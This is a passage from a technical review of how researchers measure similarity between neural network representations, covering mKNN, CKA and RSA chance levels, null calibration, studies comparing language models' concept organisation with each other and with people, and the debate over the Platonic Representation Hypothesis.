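Every animal has one of its two nearest neighbours in common between the models, so mKNN with *k* = 2 is (6 × ½) / 6 = 0.50. With *k* = 1 it is 0, because no animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models. With *k* = 5 it would be 1 for any two models, because every animal then has all the others as neighbours. For the same vectors, RSA is 0.43 and CKA is 0.44.

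### Can one model use the other's vectors?

A different approach is to convert one model's vectors into the other's and see how well this works. In *linear translation*, one looks for the matrix *B* that brings *YB* as close as possible to *X*. The score is the share of *X*'s variance that the best matrix recovers:

*R*² = 1 − min<sub>B</sub> ‖*X* − *YB*‖² / ‖*X*‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries, after centering. For the six animals *R*² is 1, because multiplying the second number by ten turns the ancestry model's vectors into the habitat model's. The two models contain exactly the same information and arrange it differently. Translation detects only the common information, while the three measures above also respond to the arrangement.

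*R*² can be high even when *Y* is unrelated to *X*. If *Y* consists of 512 random numbers per item, the best matrix will still recover about half of *X*'s variance across 1,024 items (512/1,023), and with 1,023 or more numbers per item, it will recover all of it. Researchers therefore have to fit the matrix on some items and test it on others.

*Model stitching* asks whether a translation is good enough for the other model to work with. One cuts two models, *f* and *g*, at some layer *j* and joins them with a new layer *h*:

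input → *f*<sub>1</sub> → … → *f*<sub>j</sub> → *h* → *g*<sub>j+1</sub> → … → *g*<sub>m</sub> → output.

The new layer, *h*, only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Researchers train *h*, keep both models fixed, and test the combined model on a task. If it does well, the vectors from *f* contain what the later layers of *g* need, in a form that a linear map can convert.

Huh and colleagues review several such experiments. Lenc and Vedaldi joined an image network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Merullo and colleagues connected an image model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could answer questions about pictures. Moschella and colleagues combined the front half of a model trained on English with the back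 half of one trained on French without training a connection between them, using the similarities between items as a common format.

These results are impressive, but they only show that a representation is useful for a task. The habitat and ancestry models would pass a stitching test perfectly, even though every animal's nearest neighbour differs between them. The joint is also trained, so it may account for some of the performance.

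### How unrelated vectors reach 0.80

Suppose that two models have nothing in common. For mKNN, the *k* neighbours of an item in one model are then a random choice from the *n* − 1 other items. Each has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other model, so the expected score is

*k* / (*n* − 1).

With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. With the six animals and *k* = 2, it is 2/5, or 0.40, so the score of 0.50 was only slightly better than chance.

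CKA has a much higher chance level. We can calculate it using an equivalent formula, CKA = *S*(*X*, *Y*) / √( *S*(*X*, *X*) · *S*(*Y*, *Y*) ), where *S*(*X*, *Y*) is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of *X* and every column of *Y*. To represent chance, we fill both tables, each with *d* columns, with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

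The true covariance between a column of *X* and a column of *Y* is 0, but in a sample of *n* rows it almost never comes out as exactly 0. Its expected square is 1/(*n* − 1), and there are *d*² pairs of columns, so *S*(*X*, *Y*) is about *d*²/(*n* − 1). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also for tables of unequal width, and call the quantity the null interaction energy. For *S*(*X*, *X*), each column's covariance with itself is about 1, which adds *d*. The other pairs of columns again add about *d*²/(*n* − 1). *S*(*Y*, *Y*) has the same size, so

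expected CKA ≈ [*d*²/(*n* − 1)] / [*d* + *d*²/(*n* − 1)] = *d* / (*n* − 1 + *d*).

For *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 1,024 this is 4,096/5,119, or 0.80.

The same result follows from the tables of dot products. A random vector's dot product with itself is about *d*, while its dot product with another random vector is typically only about √*d* in size, positive or negative. The two models' tables therefore match only in the *n* large values on the diagonal, and the cosine between them is about *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is again 0.80. So unrelated models get a high score because every item's dot product with itself is large in both models. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation from earlier work that gives 4,096/5,121, which also rounds to 0.80.

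| Width *d* | Chance CKA, 1,024 items | Chance CKA, 10,240 items | Chance mKNN (*k* = 10), 1,024 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.0098 |

CKA scores can rise with model size even if the models have no more in common, because larger models usually have wider vectors. Gröger and colleagues call this the *width confounder*. When they passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, CKA still rose with width.

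Real vectors are less extreme than random ones, because they vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all possible shufflings of one model's items. It is √(*p*<sub>X</sub> · *p*<sub>Y</sub>) / (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items and *p* is a model's *effective dimension*. The effective dimension is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the model's main directions. If both models have an effective dimension of 50, their chance CKA on 1,024 items is only 0.05, however wide they are. For the six animals, chance CKA is 0.27, compared with the actual score of 0.44. The chance level therefore has to be measured, because a model's width isn't enough to determine it.

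CKA's chance level can be high in practice. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures left CKA unchanged for magnetic recordings (MEG) and lowered it only slightly for fMRI scans. Murphy and colleagues recommend a *debiased* CKA, which leaves out the dot products of items with themselves. It was zero for all shuffled recordings and slightly above zero for the correctly matched fMRI scans. RSA never includes an item's distance to itself, and its chance level stayed near zero in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

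### The best of many layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs to compare, and two with 64 layers each have 4,096.

The highest score that arises by chance tends to increase with the number of layer pairs compared. If a single unrelated pair had a 5 per cent probability of passing some threshold, the probability that at least one of 100 independent pairs would pass it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. For normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 3 standard deviations above the mean for 576 independent pairs and about 3.6 for 4,096. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but deeper models are still more likely to produce a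 high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues call this the *depth confounder*. In their simulation with random layers, the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

The two effects add up because deeper models also tend to be wider. Picking the maximum also favours layers with a high effective dimension, which already have a high chance level.

### Null calibration step by step

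Gröger and colleagues propose one correction that works for any measure with a known maximum.

1. Compute the score *s* for the correctly paired items.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that its vector for "ostrich" is now paired with the other model's vector for, say, "hammer". Compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and take the 95th percentile as the threshold *τ*. With 200 shufflings, this is the 191st of the 201 scores, counted from the lowest.
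4. Rescale, so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

*s*<sub>cal</sub> = max( (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0 ).

Shuffling destroys only the pairing and leaves each model's vectors intact, including their width and effective dimension. Suppose two wide models have a CKA of 0.85 and the threshold is 0.81. The calibrated score is then (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.21.

With only six animals, we can try all 720 shufflings of the ancestry model's vectors among the six names. Half of them give an mKNN of 0.50 or more, and a fifth give 0.58, which is the 95th percentile. The real score of 0.50 is below this threshold, so the calibrated score is 0.

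Researchers who report the best score from many layer pairs have to calibrate that maximum. In each round, they shuffle the items in the same way across all layers of one model, recompute the score for every layer pair and record the highest. They repeat this 200 times and use the 200 maxima to set the threshold. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best does not work, because scores corrected this way still rose with the number of layers in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

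In the same simulations, the procedure classified unrelated vectors as similar no more than the intended 5 per cent of the time, and its results for CKA closely matched those of the debiased version. The 5 per cent limit is guaranteed only if the items are interchangeable. If a list includes "dog", "dogs" and "puppy", both models will place those words close together, and free shuffling breaks up the cluster. Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling in a way that preserves such groups.

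### The limits of a calibrated score

A positive calibrated score means that two models have more in common than two models with no relationship would. Two language models could get a positive score merely because both place common words apart from rare ones. To test whether they share a taxonomy of animals, one could shuffle animals only among others of similar frequency, so that word frequency alone could not produce a positive score.

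The size of the score is also hard to interpret. A calibrated CKA of 0.21 does not mean that the models agree on 21 per cent of their concepts, and Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true scale of similarity to check the score against. When the threshold is high, small errors in the raw score have a larger effect on the calibrated score. In the example with 0.85, a change of 0.01 in the raw score moves the calibrated score by 0.05.

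Comparing calibrated scores between pairs of models can also mislead. Suppose the best layer match is 0.60 for two small models and 0.65 for two large ones, with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.55. Calibration gives the small models 0.33 and the large ones 0.22, which reverses their order. Shi and colleagues object that the threshold for the best score across layer pairs depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best. The dispute matters because calibration removed most of the increase in CKA scores with model size, but not most of the increase in mKNN scores.

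The mKNN score depends on the number of items, even after correcting for chance. If *k* stays at 10 while the number of items grows, each item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, and the test becomes finer. When Shi and colleagues compared image models with language models, the median mKNN fell from 0.091 with 256 captioned pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. Scores from different studies are therefore easier to compare if *k* is the same fraction of the number of items in each.

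Finally, all these measures compare vectors, but models can use similar vectors differently. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes measures that compare internal vectors from measures that compare outputs, and concludes that each gives only a partial view. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and others, who could raise or lower a network's CKA with another network almost at will by moving some of its vectors, without changing what the network did.

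## Do different models relate concepts to one another in the same way?

Comparing two models' concepts requires a vector for each concept. The vector for a bare word is only a rough substitute, because a word like "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had models infer each concept from a description. They then used RSA, the correlation between two models' tables of distances between concepts, to compare how the models arranged the same concepts.

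### Inferring a concept from a description

The method works like a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description and supplies the matching word. The prompt begins with a few examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and the matching word. It ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and an arrow with nothing after it. The researchers use the vector that the model's second-to-last layer computes at this last arrow as the representation of the concept. The word that the model writes next shows whether it identified the right concept.

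For most tests, the descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. LLaMA3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, named 79.5 per cent of the objects correctly with one example in the prompt and 89.5 per cent with 24. Further examples made little difference.

To test whether a model succeeds at this by looking up each description like an entry in a table, the researchers added a false example, which paired the description of the object in question with a random letter or word. When this was the only example, LLaMA3-70B copied the random answer. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the object's real name instead. A look-up table would not behave like this, because its entry for one object would not depend on examples about others.

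Xu and colleagues also compared the vectors that LLaMA3-70B computed with 120 examples in the prompt to those it computed with fewer. The RSA score was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, even though the examples were drawn at random. So a single model keeps nearly the same arrangement of concepts from one prompt to the next, at least with this kind of prompt.

### Sixty-seven models and one reference

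The researchers ran the same test on 66 other openly available models. They chose base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They gave each model 24 examples, then used RSA to compare the models pair by pair. Models that correctly named more than 70 per cent of the objects closely resembled one another. Those that named fewer than 50 per cent differed from the more accurate models and from each other.

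Xu and colleagues then compared other models with LLaMA3-70B. Models whose arrangement of concepts was more like LLaMA3-70B's tended to name more objects correctly (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to do better on a range of other tests of language understanding and reasoning (0.83). To study scale, the researchers combined each model's number of parameters and amount of training text into one index. Models with a higher index generally resembled LLaMA3-70B more, but Qwen2-0.5B resembled it less than its fairly high index would predict. That model has only half a billion parameters, so its high index must come from the amount of its training text. The researchers suspect that its small size or the quality of that text explains the exception. Because the index combines parameters and training text, it doesn't show which matters more.

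The method itself creates part of the link with naming objects, because the model computes the vector at the arrow, just before it writes its answer. If it mistakes a banjo for a guitar, its vector for the banjo probably lies where the guitar's should, and this alone lowers its RSA score. The link with the other tests is better evidence, since they don't use this format, but it is only a correlation among models that also differ in size and training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text.

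Two years earlier, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) had raised the idea that stronger models organise concepts more similarly. It compared word vectors from four families of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, with vectors that other researchers had calculated from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. The researchers used 16,000 common English words to rotate each model's vectors into line with the Wikidata vectors. They then checked whether the right Wikidata entry was among the 50 nearest for each of the remaining 4,000 words. Vectors from an OpenAI model passed this test for more than 60 per cent of the words, compared with 1.25 per cent by chance. In all four families, larger models tended to do better.

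But Christiansen and colleagues compared the models only with Wikidata, not with one another, so two models with the same score may have matched different words. They also used a single vector for each word, which works less well for ambiguous words. In the best case, the OpenAI model correctly placed 81 per cent of words with one meaning, but 68 per cent of words with four or more.

### How a prompt moves concepts

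The models that Hu and colleagues compared mostly scored above 0.7 for similarity in how they relate words to one another. This agreement might have arisen only because the models had absorbed which words occur together, or because the same words in the same positions produce similar vectors. To test this, Hu and colleagues pooled the words of all their prompts and shuffled them, which destroyed the prompts' meaning. The models resembled each other considerably less on this scrambled text. They also resembled each other more than they resembled word2vec and GloVe, which give every word one fixed vector, and this gap widened in later layers. The researchers used the debiased form of CKA, so the width of the vectors does not explain the high scores either.

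They also took 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words and tested whether the passages that gave the word similar vectors in one model did so in another. Most pairs of models again scored above 0.7 across most layers.

Their most demanding test was a prediction. Suppose we want to know how a prompt about sensory properties will shift the vector for "hammer" in a Llama model, without running that model on "hammer". We can look in a Qwen model for words that the prompt shifts in much the same direction as "hammer", and then average the shifts of those words in Llama:

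predicted shift of "hammer" = Σ<sub>j</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub> · (shift of word *j* in Llama) / Σ<sub>j</sub> |*s*<sub>j</sub>|,

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the cosine similarity between the shifts of "hammer" and word *j* in Qwen. Hu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B as the source and three models from other companies as targets, and tested it on a fifth of their thousand words. The predictions matched both the sizes and the directions of the real shifts better than chance. With shuffled weights, the match was close to zero. So the way one model's concepts react to a prompt contains usable information about how another's will.

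Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to show these shifts in a form more similar to Qwen2.5-32B's, the strongest model in the set (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation between similarity and model size was 0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 16 models. On a second measure, which compares the main directions of movement, the correlations were 0.81 with test score and 0.67 with size, so we can't rule out an effect of size. Five of the 16 models in these calculations were smaller versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Hu and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of a model's capability from that of the quality of its training data.

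### Is the shared structure the human one?

Models could have very similar conceptual structures that differ from people's, so several researchers have compared models' concepts with human judgements. Xu and colleagues used people's similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words. Similarities between LLaMA3-70B's vectors correlated with these ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, another method with one vector per word.

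In a harder test, Xu and colleagues used LLaMA3-70B's vectors to predict which of three pictured objects people had picked as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Because people disagree with one another, the researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 67.7 per cent, so the model covered a little over half of the range between guessing and that maximum. It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. The researchers compare this to people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour also differs markedly from that of sighted people.

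*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 77 open models in words. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or to a car. The researchers used the answers to calculate a map of the objects for each model. They then rotated and scaled each map to fit one based on 4.7 million human judgements, and measured how closely the two matched.

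Instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) resembled people most. Part of this advantage may come from the test, since a base model that answers such questions erratically will produce a poor map regardless of its vectors. Larger models and those trained on more text also resembled people more, but neither property made a clear difference after controlling for the other properties.

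Studdiford and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as an approximate upper limit, but some open models with much lower test scores resembled people more closely. FastText also resembled people notably well, although it is far smaller than any of the language models. These results fit poorly with the view that models' concepts become more human as they become more capable. The FastText result also conflicts with FastText's poor results in Xu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Xu and colleagues gave the language model full descriptions and recorded its vectors, while Studdiford and colleagues gave language models single words and used their answers.

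### Broad categories and borderline members

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and psychologists have measured such differences in typicality since the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies and used them to test more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Shani and colleagues first used a clustering program to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers, and all of them beat chance. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as high as models a hundred times its size. Xu and colleagues placed 90.6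 per cent of objects in the right category using their models' vectors, but their program could use the average position of each human category, whereas Shani and colleagues' program had to find the groups without that information.

The second test was whether the vectors reflect how typical each item is of its category. If they do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between an item's closeness to its category and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and 0.38 for the best BERT model. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less well than the input layer did.

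Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. The evidence on efficiency is weaker than it looks, because their measure gives better scores to groups whose members have similar vectors, and the clustering program searches for such groups. People formed their categories without reference to any model's vectors, so those categories were likely to score worse.

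The two main results fit together easily, because agreement on broad categories puts almost no limit on disagreement about details. Suppose that two models sort 100 things into "furniture" and "not furniture", half in each. Ninety are clear cases, such as chairs and apples, and ten are borderline, such as rugs and lamps. If the models agree on all the clear cases and label the borderline ones at random, they will agree on 95 things on average. Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, is then

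(0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90

for the whole list and 0 for the ten borderline things. The same goes for typicality. If one model places the robin closest to "bird", then the crow, then the penguin, and another reverses the order, a clustering program can still put all three with the birds in both models. The broad groupings agree perfectly, while the correlation for typicality is −1.

Agreement on categories therefore doesn't imply agreement on borderline members, though it is less clear how often models disagree about them. Typicality is not quite the same as membership. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird but certainly a bird, while it is debatable whether a bandage is clothing. Shani and colleagues also compared each model with people, not with other models. Two models that each correlate with people's ratings at 0.15 could correlate with each other anywhere between −0.955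 and 1.

Nakashima and colleagues' labelling experiment provides more direct evidence. Models agreed less often about the finer distinctions deep in a taxonomy. Studdiford and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared models with people. Typical members of a category lay closer to their human positions than atypical members did, and words with several meanings lay further from theirs.

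A model may have information about typicality even when its vectors reflect it only weakly. The distance between "robin" and "bird" in an early layer may be a poor measure of that information. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Heyman and Heyman, who asked ChatGPT directly for typicality ratings and found them comparable to people's, with values of 0.60 to 0.64. Xu and colleagues had similar success with prompts about a specific feature, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

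Pedrotti and colleagues studied finer categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of everyday things, such as dogs or pasta, for 187 concepts in all, then gave eight models the same task in Italian. Agreement between models and people was low, partly because the models often made up kinds that don't exist. Only 53 per cent of Mistral-7B's answers appeared in a large collection of Italian web text, compared with 82 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. The Llama model listed real names such as "Douglas fir", then made up a "red California fir".

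The models did share some strengths and weaknesses with people. They gave the highest proportion of real answers for food and the lowest for plants, and people also named the most kinds for food and the fewest for plants. The human ranking of answers is unstable, which limits how closely any model could match it. Pedrotti and colleagues ranked people's answers twice, once by how many people gave them and once by how readily they came to mind. The two rankings had the same top answer for 77 per cent of concepts, but the same top five in the same order for only 13.9 per cent.

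### Do models agree more with each other than with people?

Different models seem to relate emotions to one another in the same way. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek R1, with 72 people in the United States. The models and people rated everyday situations that might cause emotions such as guilt or pride, with 270 situations in total for 15 emotions. Each situation was rated on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. Each emotion is thus represented by a cloud of points, one for each of its situations.

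All eight models' ratings separated different emotions more than people's ratings did, and varied less across situations involving the same emotion. A simple classifier could therefore tell the emotions apart much better from the models' ratings (F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.80) than from people's (0.26). The models also agreed with each other about a given emotion more than random groups of people did. Models from the same company were not detectably more similar to each other than to the rest, so the researchers suspect that the agreement comes from overlapping training data.

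Some of the contrast could come from noise in the human data. After removing poor responses, the researchers had an average of 3.7 ratings per question. If they split these among eight separate groups of people, each group averaged less than one rating per question. But they report that their results hold up when they control for such noise, and people's ratings did differ in consistent ways, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the contrast.

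This pattern also appears outside emotions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), models that compared answers to health questions agreed more with each other (κ = 0.445) than with people (κ = 0.128). In one example from *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), models most often completed "beggar is to poverty as child is to" with "innocence", a word that none of the human participants gave.

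### Other languages and cultures

Most of these comparisons use English, so "the human structure" usually means that of English speakers. Xu and colleagues used objects whose names are common in American English, and all of Hu and colleagues' words were English. Even neighbours who speak the same language can organise the same fish differently, as the Menominee and majority-culture fishermen did, so a model that matches one group's sorting may fit the other's badly.

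Pedrotti and colleagues tested models only in Italian, so the models' low agreement may be due more to the difficulty of naming fine subcategories than to the language. GPT-4 wrote smaller ontologies when Soares and Wassermann told it to answer in Portuguese, but we can't tell from this whether its internal concepts changed. Xu and colleagues' method could help find out. One would give the same model descriptions of the same objects in two languages, and check whether its two distance tables differ more than those of two models in one language.

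The emotion study tried to vary culture while keeping language fixed by telling models to answer as people of various nationalities. The structure of the emotions stayed essentially the same in every model. Instructions to adopt a personality, such as a neurotic one, did blur the boundaries between emotions, but the personalities that blurred them most also moved the models' ratings further from people's. All the human participants lived in the United States, so the study cannot show whether a model with a Japanese persona, for example, should have organised emotions differently.

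## Do models become more alike as they become more capable?

In experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, language models that did better on tests also organised concepts more like the strongest model in the set. Huh and colleagues had already proposed in 2024, as the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks in general converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more varied data and tasks, even if some process only pictures and others only text. Four later studies dispute what the evidence for this hypothesis shows. Most of that evidence comes from comparing image models with language models, so it bears only indirectly on whether two language models become more alike.

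### The hypothesis and the reasons for it

The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. A neural network's training data are like those shadows. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same animal, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on enough images or enough text will end up with much the same model of the world the data come from.

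This combines the claim that capable networks become alike with the claim that they do so because they approach a correct model of the world. Bansal and others had called the first the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The first claim could be true without the second, for instance if all networks learned the same errors from the same web pages.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but one that also has to name animals and judge distances has fewer options. Second, if there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to come close to it, while small ones reach different approximations. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, even when a large network could fit the same data in many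 complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suppose this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

The second and third reasons assume that there is one best or simplest representation, and the first doesn't guarantee that there is. For example, the habitat and ancestry models of the six animals differ only by a linear conversion. If one model can solve a task with a linear layer, so can the other, so adding such tasks would not make the two more alike.

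Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world made up of a series of events, each with exactly one picture and one caption. A network learns to judge whether two pictures come from events close together in time. Its best solution is to give the pictures vectors whose dot products equal, up to a constant, the logarithmic measure of co-occurrence that Nava and Wyart used for pairs of words. A second network learns the same task from captions alone. Because pictures and captions correspond one to one, two captions occur together as often as their pictures do. Both networks therefore arrive at the same table of dot products.

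Huh and colleagues, for example, arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and found roughly the same arrangement in language models. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

Outside the idealised world, the one-to-one correspondence does not hold. Captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues' own example, "I believe in the freedom of speech", is hard to draw. They suggest that two models can match only as far as their inputs contain the same information. The proof also covers only networks that learn which observations belong together, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token.

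### The original evidence

In the first experiment, Huh and colleagues grouped 78 image models by how many tasks from a standard collection they could solve, and measured mKNN, the overlap between nearest neighbours, within each group. The models that solved the most tasks resembled each other the most, while the weak ones differed more from one another.

The second experiment compared image models with language models. The researchers gave the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions, then checked whether the same items were neighbours in both kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

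Two language models may match simply because they were trained on the same web pages. That explanation is less plausible when a model trained only on pictures matches one trained only on text. However, the match between vision and language models was weak. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that missing information accounted for part of the gap.

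"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also mentions that models could become more alike because their developers have similar aims and tools, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Developers tend to build systems that imitate human performance and to choose designs that run well on the available hardware.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) raises two further problems. Researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to converge to, and the link between performance and similarity appeared only when Huh and colleagues measured similarity by nearest-neighbour overlap. The choice of measure became the main subject of the dispute.

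### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures with 12 language models and 17 image models (204 pairs). For each pair, they took the highest score across all layers, as Huh and colleagues had done, and corrected it by null calibration. Then they calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability.

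| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased linear CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, much of the upward trend in CKA disappeared, while the trend in the nearest-neighbour scores remained. These correlations measure how steadily the scores rise with capability, not by how much, so a correlation of 0.84 could reflect a small increase between low scores. Even after calibration, all 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain, by both kinds of measure.

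Gröger and colleagues then tested whether models that share neighbours also agree on how close those neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that counts only items very near each other. Its raw scores were close to 1 but fell almost to zero after calibration. So an image model and a language model may both place the ostrich next to the emu without agreeing on how close the two birds are. A further test with videos and their descriptions showed the same contrast between CKA and mKNN, although mKNN rose with the language model's capability only when the video model was large.

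From these results they derive the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, since two models with the same overall arrangement must also have the same neighbours. However, two models can have the same neighbours and still differ in their overall arrangement.

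Shi and colleagues reply that calibration may have removed the trend in CKA, because the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold. If these layers have a higher effective dimension in larger models, calibration subtracts more for those models. For LLaMA-1, one of Meta's model families, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into one of −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's vectors alone, without measuring how well the models matched. When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle of the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction.

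The debiased CKA row in the table supports their suspicion. Debiasing already corrects for vector width, and the correlation with capability was still 0.65, so the fall to −0.01 must come mostly from the correction for choosing the best layers, the disputed step. A layer chosen in advance needs no such correction, so the fixed-layer results seem the fairer test. They leave global convergence possible, though the trend may be weak even if it keeps its direction.

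### From a thousand items to fifteen million

The neighbour results also have a weakness. They come from only 1,024 items, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent and may not be very near. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the example of a car. In a small collection, an image model may pick the only other car as the nearest picture, and a language model may pick the caption of that car. In a large collection, both models find a better neighbour but no longer agree, because the image model picks a car photographed from the same angle and the language model picks a caption that names the same make.

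To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia items but searched for their neighbours in larger collections. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. With the original collection, the two models shared 13.5 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours, and the single nearest neighbour matched for 5.8 per cent of items. With 15 million items from the web, these figures fell to 0.8 and 0.1 per cent. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of each collection, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew.

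On collections of up to a million items, the drop also occurred with larger models, other families of language models, a different choice of layers and new captions of about 500 words. The remaining overlap is thousands of times higher than chance, because ten random items out of 15 million would almost never match. Koepke and colleagues argue that this is not enough to show convergence, since two identical representations would agree no matter how finely they were compared.

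They argue that this also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis. Comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items is a coarse test, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration may be little more than agreement on broad categories. The trend with capability fits this reading. With a million items, better language models no longer clearly shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but the trend returned when the comparison covered the nearest 1 per cent.

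Shi and colleagues object that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. At larger scale, neighbours are packed more closely, so a smaller difference between the models is enough to push a neighbour out of the nearest ten. On this view, Koepke and colleagues applied a stricter test to the same pair of models and did not show that the earlier agreement was spurious.

A control experiment by Koepke and colleagues provides a partial answer. When the collection grew to a million items, the overlap between two models of the same modality fell by half at most, while the overlap between picture and text models fell by a factor of about 50 for the single nearest neighbour. OpenLLaMA-3B and its 13-billion-parameter version agreed on the nearest neighbour of about 60 per cent of items throughout. So a larger collection doesn't make agreement impossible. But we would also expect this result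 from Shi and colleagues' account, because models whose distances differ little should lose few neighbours. The two accounts are compatible, since pictures and captions lead to arrangements that differ enough to change close neighbours without disturbing broad groups.

The mKNN measure has another limitation, which Koepke and colleagues point out themselves. When they paired each caption with up to 12 pictures, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA hardly changed. The image model placed several pictures for one caption close together, but the language model had only one caption to match them. A low mKNN score can therefore reflect how many pictures belong to each caption, and not only how differently the models arrange pictures and captions.

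### What pictures and text have in common

Koepke and colleagues also examined what kind of structure the two modalities share. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as breeds of dog, and had a Gemini model describe each photograph. Then they compared the agreement between an image model and a language model with the agreement between two image models.

The cross-modal pairs reached 83 to 92 per cent of the similarity between two image models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA, which depends on the order of all the distances. Longer descriptions helped at first, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. This makes it less likely that the captions had left out too much.

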